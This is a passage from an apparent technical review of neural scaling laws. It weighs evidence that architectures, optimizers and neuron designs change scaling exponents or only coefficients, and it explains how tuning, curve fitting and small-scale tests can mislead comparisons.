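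A comparison of fitted curves also suggests a constant gain. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) introduces MuonMD, a version of Muon that handles the length and direction of groups of weights separately. The curves for AdamW, Muon and MuonMD all had exponents of about 0.05. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as MuonMD. Because the exponent is so small, coefficients only about 2% and 3% lower are enough to produce those savings. The fits don't subtract an irreducible loss, but they are consistent with Liu and Gore's view that changes of this kind affect coefficients and not exponents.

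### When tuning creates the gain

A later change to Muon shows how researchers can get both the size of a gain and its trend wrong. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes weakening weight decay as the learning rate falls. It compared this method with ordinary Muon at the same base weight decay and found that the benefit was generally larger in bigger models and longer runs.

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) repeated the comparison in small mixtures of experts with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. In the smallest model, the new method appeared to save compute by a factor of 1.52 when both methods used the same settings. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each method, the factor fell to 1.03. The shared settings had made weight decay too strong for both methods, but the new method applies only about 73% as much decay over a training run, so it was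 closer to its best setting.

Tuning also reversed the trend. The table shows how much lower the new method's prediction error was than the old one's, in bits per byte of text.

| Active parameters | Advantage at shared settings | Advantage after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

With shared settings, the benefit seemed to shrink as model size increased, but with tuned settings it grew. This growth is uncertain because Xin trained the two larger sizes with only one random seed per setting, and some of the best settings lay outside the range tested. When Xin predicted the largest model's settings from those of the smaller models instead of fitting them, the error rose by 0.0014 to 0.0020, a large fraction of the difference Xin was trying to measure.

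The major comparisons therefore give quite different kinds of evidence.

| Comparison | Compute-equivalent gain | Change with scale | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues: experts against dense | 20 at 10^20, over 40 at 10^25 | Grows | Separate curves for each design |
| Tian and colleagues: experts against dense | 2.9 at 10^18, 7.2 at 10^22 | Grows | Power law fitted to the gain |
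| Li, Xuyang and colleagues: equal total parameters | About 1.4 at 2 billion parameters | Unknown | No fitted curve |
| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*: MuonMD against AdamW | 2.01 | Holds | Exponent fitted for each optimizer |
| Qiu and colleagues: matrix-based optimizers against AdamW | About 1.4 | Holds | Speedups at several sizes |
| Wen and colleagues: matrix-based optimizers against AdamW | 1.4 falling to 1.1 | Shrinks | Speedups at four sizes |
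| Xin: weakening weight decay | 1.03 in the smallest model | May grow | Differences in error at three sizes |

Tian et al., Qiu et al., Wen et al. and Xin et al. each tuned both the baseline and the new method, though none could search every setting at the largest sizes. Of the four, only Tian et al. fitted the gain as a power of compute, so their result is the best evidence in the table for an improvement that depends on scale.

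### Running the same layers more than once

A looped Transformer sends its signals through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can perform a longer series of steps without adding parameters. If larger models solve more problems that need many steps, looping might help them more than it helps small ones.

*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by a team whose first author is also named Wang. The experiment compared a mixture of experts that ran its middle layers twice with one that ran every layer once. The two had nearly the same total parameters, operations per token, and memory for earlier tokens. The looped design's best loss fell faster as the compute budget grew. On practical tests, its advantage was largest in computer code, and it was also larger on longer texts and when the prompt contained more examples.

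The team also had to change the network's width, number of experts and attention layers to keep the resources equal. The steeper curve therefore reflects the whole design, and looping may be only part of the reason. Chen and colleagues, who also studied recursion, found a slightly larger exponent in one of their architectures. Together these results make it harder to argue that no change to a Transformer affects its slope, but the differences are small enough that tuning could still explain them.

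### Building the structure of a task into a network

Some of the clearest reports of changed exponents come from outside standard language models. A neural force field is a network that predicts the forces on atoms from their positions, which lets chemists simulate molecules. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, but an equivariant network has the rule built into its structure, so its predictions rotate with the molecule.

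Wang, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) found that building the right symmetry into a network changes the scaling exponents for parameters, data and compute. If so, the benefit grows with the size of the network, and enlarging an ordinary network is an increasingly poor substitute. One might have expected only a fixed saving in data, because the network no longer has to be trained on each molecule in many orientations.

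Wang also cites experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues (2025) on artificial languages whose simple rules combine symbols into larger and larger groups. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring symbols together and reuse the same weights at every position, improved faster with scale than Transformers. The convolutional networks' structure matched the way the languages were built. The Transformer's slope is evidently not the best on every task, so an architecture may scale well on one kind of problem and poorly on another.

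For brains, this suggests a narrower version of Yudkowsky's claim. A change in wiring could make extra neurons much more valuable for tasks with a certain structure, such as tracking objects or understanding sequences of actions, without doing so for every kind of thinking. Whether such a change would produce general intelligence depends on how many useful tasks share that structure.

### More neurons or more complex ones

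Most of these experiments count parameters or operations, not neurons. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, ask more directly when another neuron is worth adding. They built networks in which each neuron can be simple or complex, and divided a fixed number of parameters among them:

P = N·(k_e + k_c)

A layer has N neurons and a total budget of P parameters. Each neuron uses k_e parameters for internal processing and k_c for incoming connections. If P is fixed, adding neurons therefore means making each one simpler or giving it fewer connections.

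The neurons are loosely modeled on cells in the cortex. Each groups its inputs into branches, much as a real neuron's dendrites do, and combines them with several internal memories that fade at different speeds. A small network inside the neuron updates these memories, and the neuron then sends a single number to other neurons. Doubling the number of memories roughly quadruples the neuron's internal parameters.

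Spieler and colleagues tested the networks on adding two spoken digits and on predicting the next character in Wikipedia articles. Increasing the number of neurons, their complexity or the number of connections improved performance when the other two stayed fixed. With a fixed budget, however, the best networks had an intermediate number of moderately complex neurons, rather than very many simple neurons or a few complex ones.

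Larger budgets favoured both more neurons and more complex ones. In the Wikipedia task, quadrupling the layer's budget moved the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memories each to 1,024 neurons with 25 memories each, doubling the parameters available to each neuron. The optimum also appeared when the researchers measured the budget in operations or running time.

To explain this, they treated each neuron as a noisy channel that carries some information about the task. The total information in the layer is

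I = ½·Σ log₂(1 + r·i^(−β)), summed over neurons i = 1 to N

Here r is a neuron's signal-to-noise ratio, which rises with its internal complexity up to a limit. The exponent β measures how much later neurons repeat what earlier ones carry. A larger β makes the value of additional neurons fall faster.

The formula shows how better neurons make additional neurons worth more. Suppose β is 1 and r doubles from 10 to 20. The information from the first neuron rises by 27%, from 1.73 to 2.20 bits, while the information from the hundredth rises by 91%, from 0.069 to 0.132 bits. Far along the series, doubling r almost exactly doubles what each added neuron contributes. Increasing r therefore resembles increasing software quality k in the toy model of brain size.

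When β is below 1, reducing it would instead give an advantage that widens as the network grows. For large N, the contributions of late neurons add up roughly as N^(1−β), so lowering β from 0.8 to 0.7 would raise the exponent from 0.2 to 0.3. Spieler and colleagues found that β fell when neurons had more connections, which they attribute to better coordination between neurons. In the Wikipedia task, networks improved much faster with added neurons when connections per neuron grew in proportion to the network, partly because the extra connections added parameters.

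A single design rule, increasing each neuron's internal parameters and connections in proportion to the number of neurons, performed well on both tasks over about a thousandfold range in parameters. The total number of parameters then grows as the square of the number of neurons, so a network with a hundred times as many parameters has only ten times as many neurons. According to the fitted formula, the rule should eventually fail, because beyond about 70 memories per neuron in the Wikipedia task, extra complexity would no longer reduce the noise. The networks that followed the rule had at most 20 memories per neuron.

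These experiments support the claim that the value of another neuron depends on how the neurons are designed and connected. They also make it less surprising that human evolution involved changes to both, such as the human-specific gene that gave mouse neurons more connections. But Spieler and colleagues used one family of artificial neurons and a fixed training setup, which probably suited some designs better than others. They also counted parameters, while a brain has to supply its neurons with energy. A complex neuron with thousands of connections may use far more energy than its parameter count suggests.

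## Evidence from theory: can an architecture change the exponent of a scaling law?

Most measured differences in exponent between architectures are only a few percent. The main exception is the old LSTM, whose exponent is more than a quarter smaller than the Transformer's. A theory that derived the exponent from more basic facts could help decide which of these differences are real. Several such theories exist, but they conflict on whether architecture affects the exponent at all.

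### Early experiments in which only the data mattered

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) found that better designs lowered learning curves without making them steeper. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of each dataset, and looked for the best network size for each portion. This took roughly 50 years of processor time. Error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents from 0.07 to 0.35, whereas most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. The exponent differed between kinds of task, but different architectures and optimizers had about the same exponent on any one task.

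Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, using English-to-German translation with up to 512 million sentence pairs. They compared a standard Transformer, a simpler Transformer like those in GPT models, and a hybrid that read the English with a Transformer and wrote the German with an LSTM, each with about 300 million parameters. When data were the limiting factor, an exponent of about 1/4 fitted all three, and only the coefficients differed. At that exponent, an architecture with a 5% larger coefficient needs 1.05^4, or about 1.22, times as much data to reach the same loss, however large the dataset.

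The result is weaker evidence about LSTMs than it seems, because half of the hybrid was a Transformer. Bansal and colleagues also fitted one shared exponent to the architectures and checked that the fit was good, which could hide small differences. They said they did not know whether the finding would hold for very different architectures. Replacing human translations in the data with another model's translations did make the exponent clearly worse.

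### How data could set the exponent

Bahri and colleagues explain such results geometrically. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but photographs of faces differ mainly in a smaller number of ways, such as lighting, angle and expression. The number of independent ways the data vary is their intrinsic dimension, d. A network in effect divides the range of inputs into small regions and makes a separate prediction in each. Halving the width of every region requires 2^d times as many regions, and so 2^d times as many parameters or examples. If the network fits a straight-line approximation in each region, its squared error falls as the fourth power of the width, which gives an exponent of 4/d, or 0.1 for data with 40 dimensions.

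In experiments on artificial data of known dimension d, the exponents were close to 4/d. The relationship was less clear on real images. Merging the 100 categories of one image dataset into broader ones did not change the exponent, but adding noise to the images in a similar dataset changed it substantially.

Architecture can still affect the exponent under this account. The 4 in 4/d comes from approximating the target with straight lines. A network that fits a parabola in each region, as Queiruga's gated networks do, would have an exponent of 6/d on a smooth target. Bahri and colleagues found that the exponent rose with a network's width up to a point, and that features learned in training scaled noticeably better than random ones.

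Text has no obvious equivalent of lighting or angle, so other theories start from how often things occur. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats a network's ability as a collection of many separate skills. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises the model's assumptions: each skill is either learned or not, networks learn the most useful skills first, and the frequency with which skills are needed follows a power law.

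Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+p)). A network that has learned the n most common skills still makes errors on the rest, and adding up their frequencies gives a loss proportional to n^(−p). If the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of parameters, the exponent for network size is p. With D tokens of text, the k-th skill comes up about D·k^(−(1+p)) times. If each skill takes the same number of examples to learn, the network can learn about D^(1/(1+p)) skills, so the exponent for data is p/(1+p).

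An architecture that stores twice as many skills per parameter multiplies the loss by the same factor at every size. At p = 0.3 that factor is 2^(−0.3), which cuts the loss by about 19%. The exponent would change only if the number of skills per parameter changed with size. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same two exponents from a model of how data points form clusters, although it suggests that networks learn many skills gradually in parallel rather than one at a time.

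### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated an exponent from measurements of the text itself. They start from the idea that a network with more data can make use of words further back. Two facts about a text then matter:

- The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β).
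- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its floor as n^(−γ).

In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is proportional to D^(−1/2). The network can detect a correlation only if it is larger than the noise, so the furthest useful distance is about

n* = D^(1/(2β))

The reducible loss is then the uncertainty that remains when the network knows the previous n* tokens:

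(n*)^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, the measured values were β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which give an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the formula predicts 0.141. The measured learning curves of two kinds of Transformer agreed with these exponents, although no part of the formula was fitted to the curves. The formula also predicts that doubling the useful distance in TinyStories takes about 3.4 times as much text.

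The formula assumes that a network quickly learns to use everything within the useful distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect many deep architectures to do this, so these would share an exponent but differ, perhaps a lot, in their coefficients. They expect shallow networks not to meet this assumption and to have much smaller exponents. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) reports a similar result in a different setting, where networks with one or two layers gained less from added data than deeper ones.

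In their experiments, the useful distance reached only a few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and use contexts of more than 100,000, where other limits may matter more. The theory also covers only the exponent for data, and only when network size and compute are not limiting.

### Fixed exponents from softmax, width and depth

Liu and Gore argue that today's exponents come from general features of language models and hardly depend on the details of the data. They divide the reducible loss into three parts.

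The first is due to unfinished training. A language model's last step, softmax, converts a score for each possible token into a probability. When the right token has a probability of 99%, the error signal on its score is only 0.01, and at 99.9% it is 0.001. Learning therefore slows as predictions become more confident. In Liu and Gore's analysis, the loss falls as τ^(-1/3), where τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates of all the steps.

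Another part of the loss comes from limited width. A model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap and interfere. In m dimensions, the average squared overlap of two random directions is 1/m, and the resulting loss also falls as 1/m.

The last part comes from limited depth. If many layers make similar, slightly inaccurate corrections, their errors partly cancel, as they do when someone averages repeated measurements. With ℓ layers, this part of the loss falls as 1/ℓ. A network whose layers instead traced out one smooth process in finer and finer steps would improve much faster, as 1/ℓ³, but Liu and Gore think real language models behave more like the averaging case. Altogether,

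L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L0

The exponent for compute follows from this. A Transformer has about 12·m²·ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow together, the number of parameters N grows as m³, and both 1/m and 1/ℓ fall as N^(−1/3). In ordinary training every step uses new text, so training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, D:

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_N/N^(1/3) + L0

Compute C is 6·N·D, and the best split increases both N and D as the square root of C. The reducible loss therefore falls as C^(−1/6).

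Halving it takes 64 (2^6) times as much compute, with eight times the parameters and eight times the text. The network is twice as wide and twice as deep, so it has about four times as many neurons. In this theory, an architecture of the current kind can lower the coefficients but can't change those numbers. The formulas show how much lower coefficients would save.

| Coefficient cut by half | Fall in reducible loss at equal compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
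|---|---|---|
| Depth, c_ℓ | 11% | 2 |
| Width, c_m | 21% | 4 |
| Data, c_D | 29% | 8 |

These gains are the same at every scale if developers choose the best shape and the best division of compute at each scale. The exact shape matters little. Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio of width to depth for DeepMind's Chinchilla models is about 64, but any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%.

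### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore tested the formula on three families of models. The Pythia family has eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with saved copies from many stages of training. In four of them, Liu and Gore fitted the exponent for training time as a free parameter and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. Pythia gave weaker evidence about width and depth, because it covers few sizes and they left out the two smallest models. The Chinchilla results cover more shapes and sizes, and the formula also fitted them well once models with too little training were removed. The third family, Farseer, supports the one-third power for parameters, but it cannot separate the effects of width and depth because the two are exactly proportional in its models.

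In their main fits, Liu and Gore set the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients. A good match shows that the data are compatible with one-third, but nearby values might fit as well. All three model families are dense Transformers, so the fits don't test whether a different architecture would have the same exponents. Liu and Gore expect mixtures of experts and looped Transformers to change only the coefficients. That is hard to reconcile with the growing gain that Tian and colleagues found for mixtures of experts, which implies an exponent about a tenth larger.

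The theory also applies only to large, well-trained models. The Transformers and LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues compared had fewer than 30 million parameters, less than half as many as the smallest Pythia model. Their exponents, such as the Transformer's 0.093, could therefore differ from one-sixth without refuting the theory.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) provides evidence both for and against fixed exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small Transformers to predict a random walk, which moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour in a network of about 8,000 points. The sequences contained no power laws, but the loss still followed one, so a scaling law does not require power laws in the data. The exponents still depended on the data, however. When they moved from text in which each word depended only on the previous one to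 more realistic text, the exponent for parameters fell from about 0.98 to 0.5, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

The training method seemed to matter too. On real text, the exponent for parameters was about 0.35 with the usual rules for starting weights and learning rates, and about 0.5 with newer rules designed to keep features changing at the same rate in wider networks. The two experiments also used different context and batch sizes, and Barkeshli and colleagues call the result preliminary.

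### Learning features can make the curve steeper

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, show mathematically how changing the way a network learns can raise a scaling exponent. They compare two ways of training the same network. In "lazy" training, the network's features stay almost the same as they were at random initialization, and the network learns only how to combine them. In feature learning, the features themselves change to suit the task.

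Suppose that a lazy network's loss falls with training time t as t^(−r). The exponent r is larger when the initial features suit the task better. For tasks with r below 1, which Bordelon and colleagues call hard, feature learning keeps strengthening the useful features, and this speeds up further learning. If the new exponent is χ, they find that the speed of learning grows as t^(1−χ), so after time t the network has done as much learning as a lazy one would in a time proportional to t^(2−χ). Its loss is then t^(−r(2−χ)), and since this must equal t^(−χ),

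χ = r·(2 − χ), so χ = 2r/(1 + r)

With r = 0.2, the exponent rises to 0.33, and for very hard tasks it almost doubles. If r is above 1, the features need to change only a limited amount, which may lower the coefficient but does not affect the exponent.

The exponent for network size does not change in this model, so the benefit for compute is smaller. If that exponent is 0.3 and r is 0.2, the compute exponent rises from 0.12 to about 0.16. A thousandfold increase in compute would then make the compute-equivalent gain from feature learning about five times larger.

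Bordelon and colleagues tested the theory on four-layer networks that learned functions defined on a circle, and it predicted the exponents accurately. The activation function also mattered, because it determines which features the network starts with. For one jagged target, their formulas give an exponent of 0.67 with ReLU and 0.40 with squared ReLU, whose smoother features suit the target less well. Queiruga's parabolas helped on smooth targets, so the best activation function may depend on the task, though the exponent in that case was for network size.

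The improved exponent also matched on a large set of artificial handwritten digits. On small colour photographs it matched at first, but the network later improved faster than predicted. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, found that the compute exponents of networks that learn features differed substantially from those of a simplified model with fixed features.

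Transformers and LSTMs both learn features, so this mechanism alone can't explain a difference between them. But r depends on the architecture as well as the task. The theory predicts that if one architecture has a larger r than another in lazy training, it will keep a larger exponent when both learn features. However, the derivation uses squared error and plain gradient descent, while language models use softmax and optimizers such as AdamW. It is unclear how much of the result carries over.

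### One dataset, several possible exponents

*Coupled Scaling*, the theoretical paper by Wang, goes further and shows that the exponent can vary even when the structure of the data is fixed. In its model, a task consists of patterns, and missing the j-th most important one adds an error of j^(−b). If a network learns the patterns strictly in order of importance, the number it has learned determines the loss. But a network may skip an important pattern and learn many later ones. For example, a network that has learned patterns 1, 2, 4 and 6 has learned four patterns, but its unbroken run from the first pattern is only two long.

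Suppose b is 1.6 and the unbroken run grows as the 0.25 power of the network's capacity. The exponent can then be anything from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on how many patterns the network learns beyond the first gap. Two architectures trained on the same data could have different exponents in this range if different patterns are easy for them to learn.

Wang lists four ways in which a change to a learning system might affect its curve:

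- It may change what the network can represent at all, and so where its loss levels off. Wang also puts the steeper curves of neural force fields with built-in symmetry under this heading.
- It may change the order in which the network learns. Feature learning belongs here, and so do some optimizers, which have changed exponents in simplified models.
- It may change how much the things a network has learned interfere with one another.
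- It may change how data and compute grow with the network. Clark and colleagues' pessimistic forecast for mixtures of experts, based on a fixed amount of text, is probably an example.

Wang also discusses evidence for shared exponents. For instance, Volkova and colleagues made steadier forecasts for several optimizers by using the exponents measured with AdamW for all of them and adjusting only how efficiently each used its resources.

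### Do the theories conflict?

Some of the disagreement comes from treating different exponents as the same. Cagnetta and colleagues predict how loss falls with data, Bordelon and colleagues mainly predict how it falls with training time, and most laboratories care about how it falls with compute. An architecture could change one of these exponents without changing the others.

The theories also allow different architectures to share an exponent. Liu and Gore, like Cagnetta and colleagues, borrow the idea of a universality class from physics, where very different materials can have the same exponents near a change of state. Deep softmax Transformers might form one class, within which design changes affect only coefficients, and shallow networks might belong to a class with a worse exponent. The evidence on recurrent networks fits this quite well, since the redesigned xLSTM has nearly the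 same slope as a Transformer, and the old LSTM with a flatter slope had only one layer. Cagnetta and colleagues also think a better class than the Transformer's could exist, because convolutional networks improve faster on some artificial languages.

The weakness of this explanation is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which class an architecture belongs to. If researchers assign architectures to classes after seeing their slopes, almost any result will fit. Wang proposes a stricter test, in which researchers train two architectures on two tasks and measure how quickly each picks up the important patterns before comparing their exponents. If one architecture learns faster on the first task and the other on the second, the order of their exponents should reverse between the tasks.

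The theories still conflict on the exponent for text data. Cagnetta and colleagues predict 0.14 and 0.19, while Liu and Gore predict one-third. Liu and Gore suggest that the lower values apply early in training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and the higher value applies later. The two theories also have different implications for reusing text. If progress depends on the number of training steps, as Liu and Gore think, further passes over good text should keep lowering the loss. If noise in a finite sample is the limit, repeating the sample should help much less, because the noise stays the same.

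### How a fit can change the exponent

Some differences between measured exponents may come from the fitting alone. The assumed irreducible loss has an especially large effect. Suppose an old algorithm has a loss of 3.0 at 10^18 operations and 2.1 at 10^22, and the true irreducible loss is 1.8. The reducible loss falls from 1.2 to 0.3, a factor of 4 over four powers of ten, so the exponent is log₁₀(4)/4, or about 0.15. A new algorithm with 10% less reducible loss at both budgets has losses of 2.88 and 2.07 and the same exponent. The table shows what a researcher would find by assuming other values for the irreducible loss.

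| Assumed irreducible loss | Exponent of the old algorithm | Exponent of the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (left out) | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| 1.5 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| 1.8 (correct) | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| 1.9 | 0.185 | 0.190 |
| 2.0 | 0.250 | 0.275 |

If the floor is too low, both exponents come out too small, and the reverse happens if it is too high. Either error also makes a scale-invariant improvement look scale-dependent. With a floor only 0.1 too high, the new algorithm's exponent appears about 3% larger than the old one's, which is similar to the differences reported for SwiGLU and recursive architectures. With no floor, it appears 7% smaller. Beck and colleagues left out the floor when they compared xLSTM with the Transformer. xLSTM had the lower loss, so its slightly smaller exponents may be partly an effect of that omission.

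More measurements between the two budgets would help, but they would have to be precise. At 10^20 operations, the old algorithm's loss would be 2.42 if the floor were 1.7, 2.40 if it were 1.8, and 2.37 if it were 1.9. Noise from imperfect tuning can easily hide differences of about 1%.

The problem also occurs with real models. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted results from six Pythia models, and leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) fitted four formulas to the learning curves of language models. The two with an explicit floor gave exponents for data close to one-third, while the other two, including the one Bansal and colleagues had used, gave much smaller values. This supports Liu and Gore's figure and suggests that some of the lower published exponents come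 from the choice of formula.

Uneven tuning across model sizes can also change a curve's slope. Suppose the true exponent is 0.10, and researchers tune the smallest model perfectly but waste half of the largest model's compute through a bad learning rate. Over a thousandfold range of compute, the fitted exponent would be 0.09.

A narrow range of sizes makes all these errors harder to notice. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image-recognition Transformer on up to 500 million examples and found that exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted its learning curve almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but when they continued training to between one and two billion examples, 0.40 predicted the results better. They therefore recommend judging an exponent by how well it predicts results outside the range used to fit it. Tian and colleagues checked a prediction this way by training a large mixture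 of experts, and found roughly the gain they had predicted. Nobody has yet done the same for the LSTM's flatter slope, although most of the Transformer's estimated advantage depends on it.

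## Evidence from practice: choosing architectures by how they scale

A laboratory planning a large training run has to choose an architecture before theorists agree on what determines the scaling exponents. Training every candidate at full size would cost too much, so researchers train each one at several smaller sizes, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate it to the planned budget. This series of tests is called a scaling ladder.

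OpenRSI, an open project that builds tests for AI research agents, has published a preview of a test in which agents try to design a better optimizer. The test uses a ladder of six training scales. The lowest rung trains a network of 550 million parameters on 2.9 billion tokens, which takes 17.6 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The highest trains a network of 2.5 billion parameters on 18.6 billion tokens, which takes 2,932 GPU-hours. The top rung uses about 82% of the ladder's total GPU-hours, so discarding bad designs before they reach it saves most of the computing time they would otherwise take.

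The researchers at Ant Group who studied mixtures of experts worked this way, and checked their prediction with one large run.

### When a small test picks the wrong design

An invented example shows why one rung isn't enough. Let x be compute in units of 10^18 operations, and suppose that two designs follow these curves:

Design A: L = 1.8 + 1.20·x^(−0.08)

Design B: L = 1.8 + 1.30·x^(−0.10)

| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B |
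|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10^18 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 10^19 | 2.80 | 2.83 |
| 10^20 | 2.63 | 2.62 |
| 10^24 | 2.20 | 2.13 |

At 10^18 operations, A matches B's loss with 37% of the compute, so a researcher who tested both designs at that scale would choose A. The curves cross at x = (1.30/1.20)^(1/0.02), or about 55, which is 5.5 × 10^19 operations. At 10^24 operations, A would need about 12 times as much compute as B to reach the same loss.

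A researcher who tested at 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 would see A win every time, but by shrinking margins of 0.19, 0.10 and 0.03. Extending the two curves would correctly predict that B is ahead at 10^20. Together, the three tests use about 1/90,000 of the compute of a run at 10^24, which is little compared with the compute that would be wasted by training the worse architecture at that scale.

The extrapolation is also sensitive to tuning errors. If a poor learning rate raised B's loss at 10^19 by 0.07, or about 2.5%, the extrapolated curves would favour A at 10^24. The comparisons of Muon with AdamW contained tuning errors about this large.

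Natural selection cannot extrapolate to larger brains, because a mutation spreads only if it helps the animals that carry it, with brains of the size they have now. In a species with small brains, a mutation that replaced design A with design B would make its carriers slightly worse at thinking and would tend to disappear, however valuable B might have been to descendants with much larger brains. Scalable algorithms can therefore evolve only as a by-product of selection for immediate benefits. B might spread if it also made neurons require fewer resources, for instance, or if brains using A had already grown past the size at which B outperforms A.

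This could support Yudkowsky's argument that better brain algorithms took a long time to evolve, because evolution does not favour scalability for its own sake. But it also means that the algorithms that did evolve must have been useful in small brains first. Engineers with a scaling ladder can find designs like B that evolution would not have selected, so the history of brains may be a poor guide to how common such designs are.

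### Changes to the Transformer that failed to carry over

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to the Transformer, but developers had adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 of these proposals against an ordinary Transformer with 223 million parameters. They rebuilt each one in the same code and held fixed the training settings and either the number of parameters or operations.

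Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly small changes, such as SwiGLU and simpler normalization, or designs that used more parameters or ran more slowly. Several others that helped came from the codebase the team used for its tests. To check its implementations, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new version was correct.

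These results show that an improvement may not carry over to different code or a different task. They are sometimes cited as evidence that improvements vanish at scale, but nearly all the models were the same size.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of size directly in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* by training more than 100 models, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, across ten architectures. The table gives the loss on held-out text for five of these architectures at five standard sizes.

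| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Transformer with gated units | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The scaling curves of the Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, and the ordinary Transformer cross. The Evolved Transformer was slightly better at the smallest size and clearly worse at the largest, even though its largest version used about 12% more operations. Lightweight convolution, which mixes information only between neighbouring positions, almost matched the Transformer at first but stopped improving at the top two sizes. This looks like the early plateau of an architecture that can't represent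 some patterns at any size. The Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, gained only half as much as the Transformer from Base to Large.

Tay and colleagues concluded that the ordinary Transformer scaled best overall, although other designs often beat it at particular sizes. The comparison somewhat favoured it, because all the models used a training recipe close to that of T5, a family of ordinary Transformers. Large models also trained for no more steps than small ones. The largest mixture of experts did worse than the next largest, and Tay and colleagues warn that they had scaled it up poorly. Later groups that trained mixtures of experts on more text and tuned them separately found an advantage that grew with compute.

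The gated units are another reason for caution. Their lead disappeared by the largest size here, but SwiGLU, a gated unit, increased its lead in Nvidia's later comparison. Nvidia kept the number of parameters equal, whereas the smallest gated model in the table had 26 million parameters against the Transformer's 16 million, so much of its early lead may have come from its size.

### A repeat of the test in 2026

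In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes (their count of 20 includes the baseline). They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens with the same recipe and scored it by its average on 12 standard tests. They also trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to see how much its score varied by chance.

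Of the 19 changes compared, six appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. With that many comparisons, a few are likely to look good by luck. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained: Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which changes where normalization happens.

The researchers then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Training with HybridNorm broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 on all three random seeds. Its type of normalization is known to let signals grow with depth, and the larger network had 28 layers instead of 24. Training also broke down with two other changes. A different learning rate might have prevented the failures for all three changes, but a developer who had relied on the smaller test would have discovered the problem only after paying for the larger run.

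Seven promising changes trained successfully at 3 billion parameters, and all seven still beat the baseline, but their order changed. Softpick fell from first to sixth, while a combination of two common components rose from sixth to first. The correlation between the rankings at 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters was −0.27. With only seven items, that is compatible with no relationship or a moderate positive one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a test at 1.2 billion parameters can show whether a change helps, but not which change will help most at the next size.

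All seven gains were larger at 3 billion parameters than at 1.2 billion, so they might grow with scale. But the team trained the larger baseline only once, and if that run happened to score badly, every gain measured against it would look too big.

The experiment also showed that ladders measuring only loss can mislead. One change replaced softmax in attention with a sigmoid, so the weights no longer had to add up to one. The loss rose by 2.4%, but the average test score dropped from 48% to 32%. A laboratory comparing only losses might have considered the design nearly as good as the baseline. The xLSTM study also compared only loss and speed, so its result may not carry over to test scores.

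### Architecture search by AI systems

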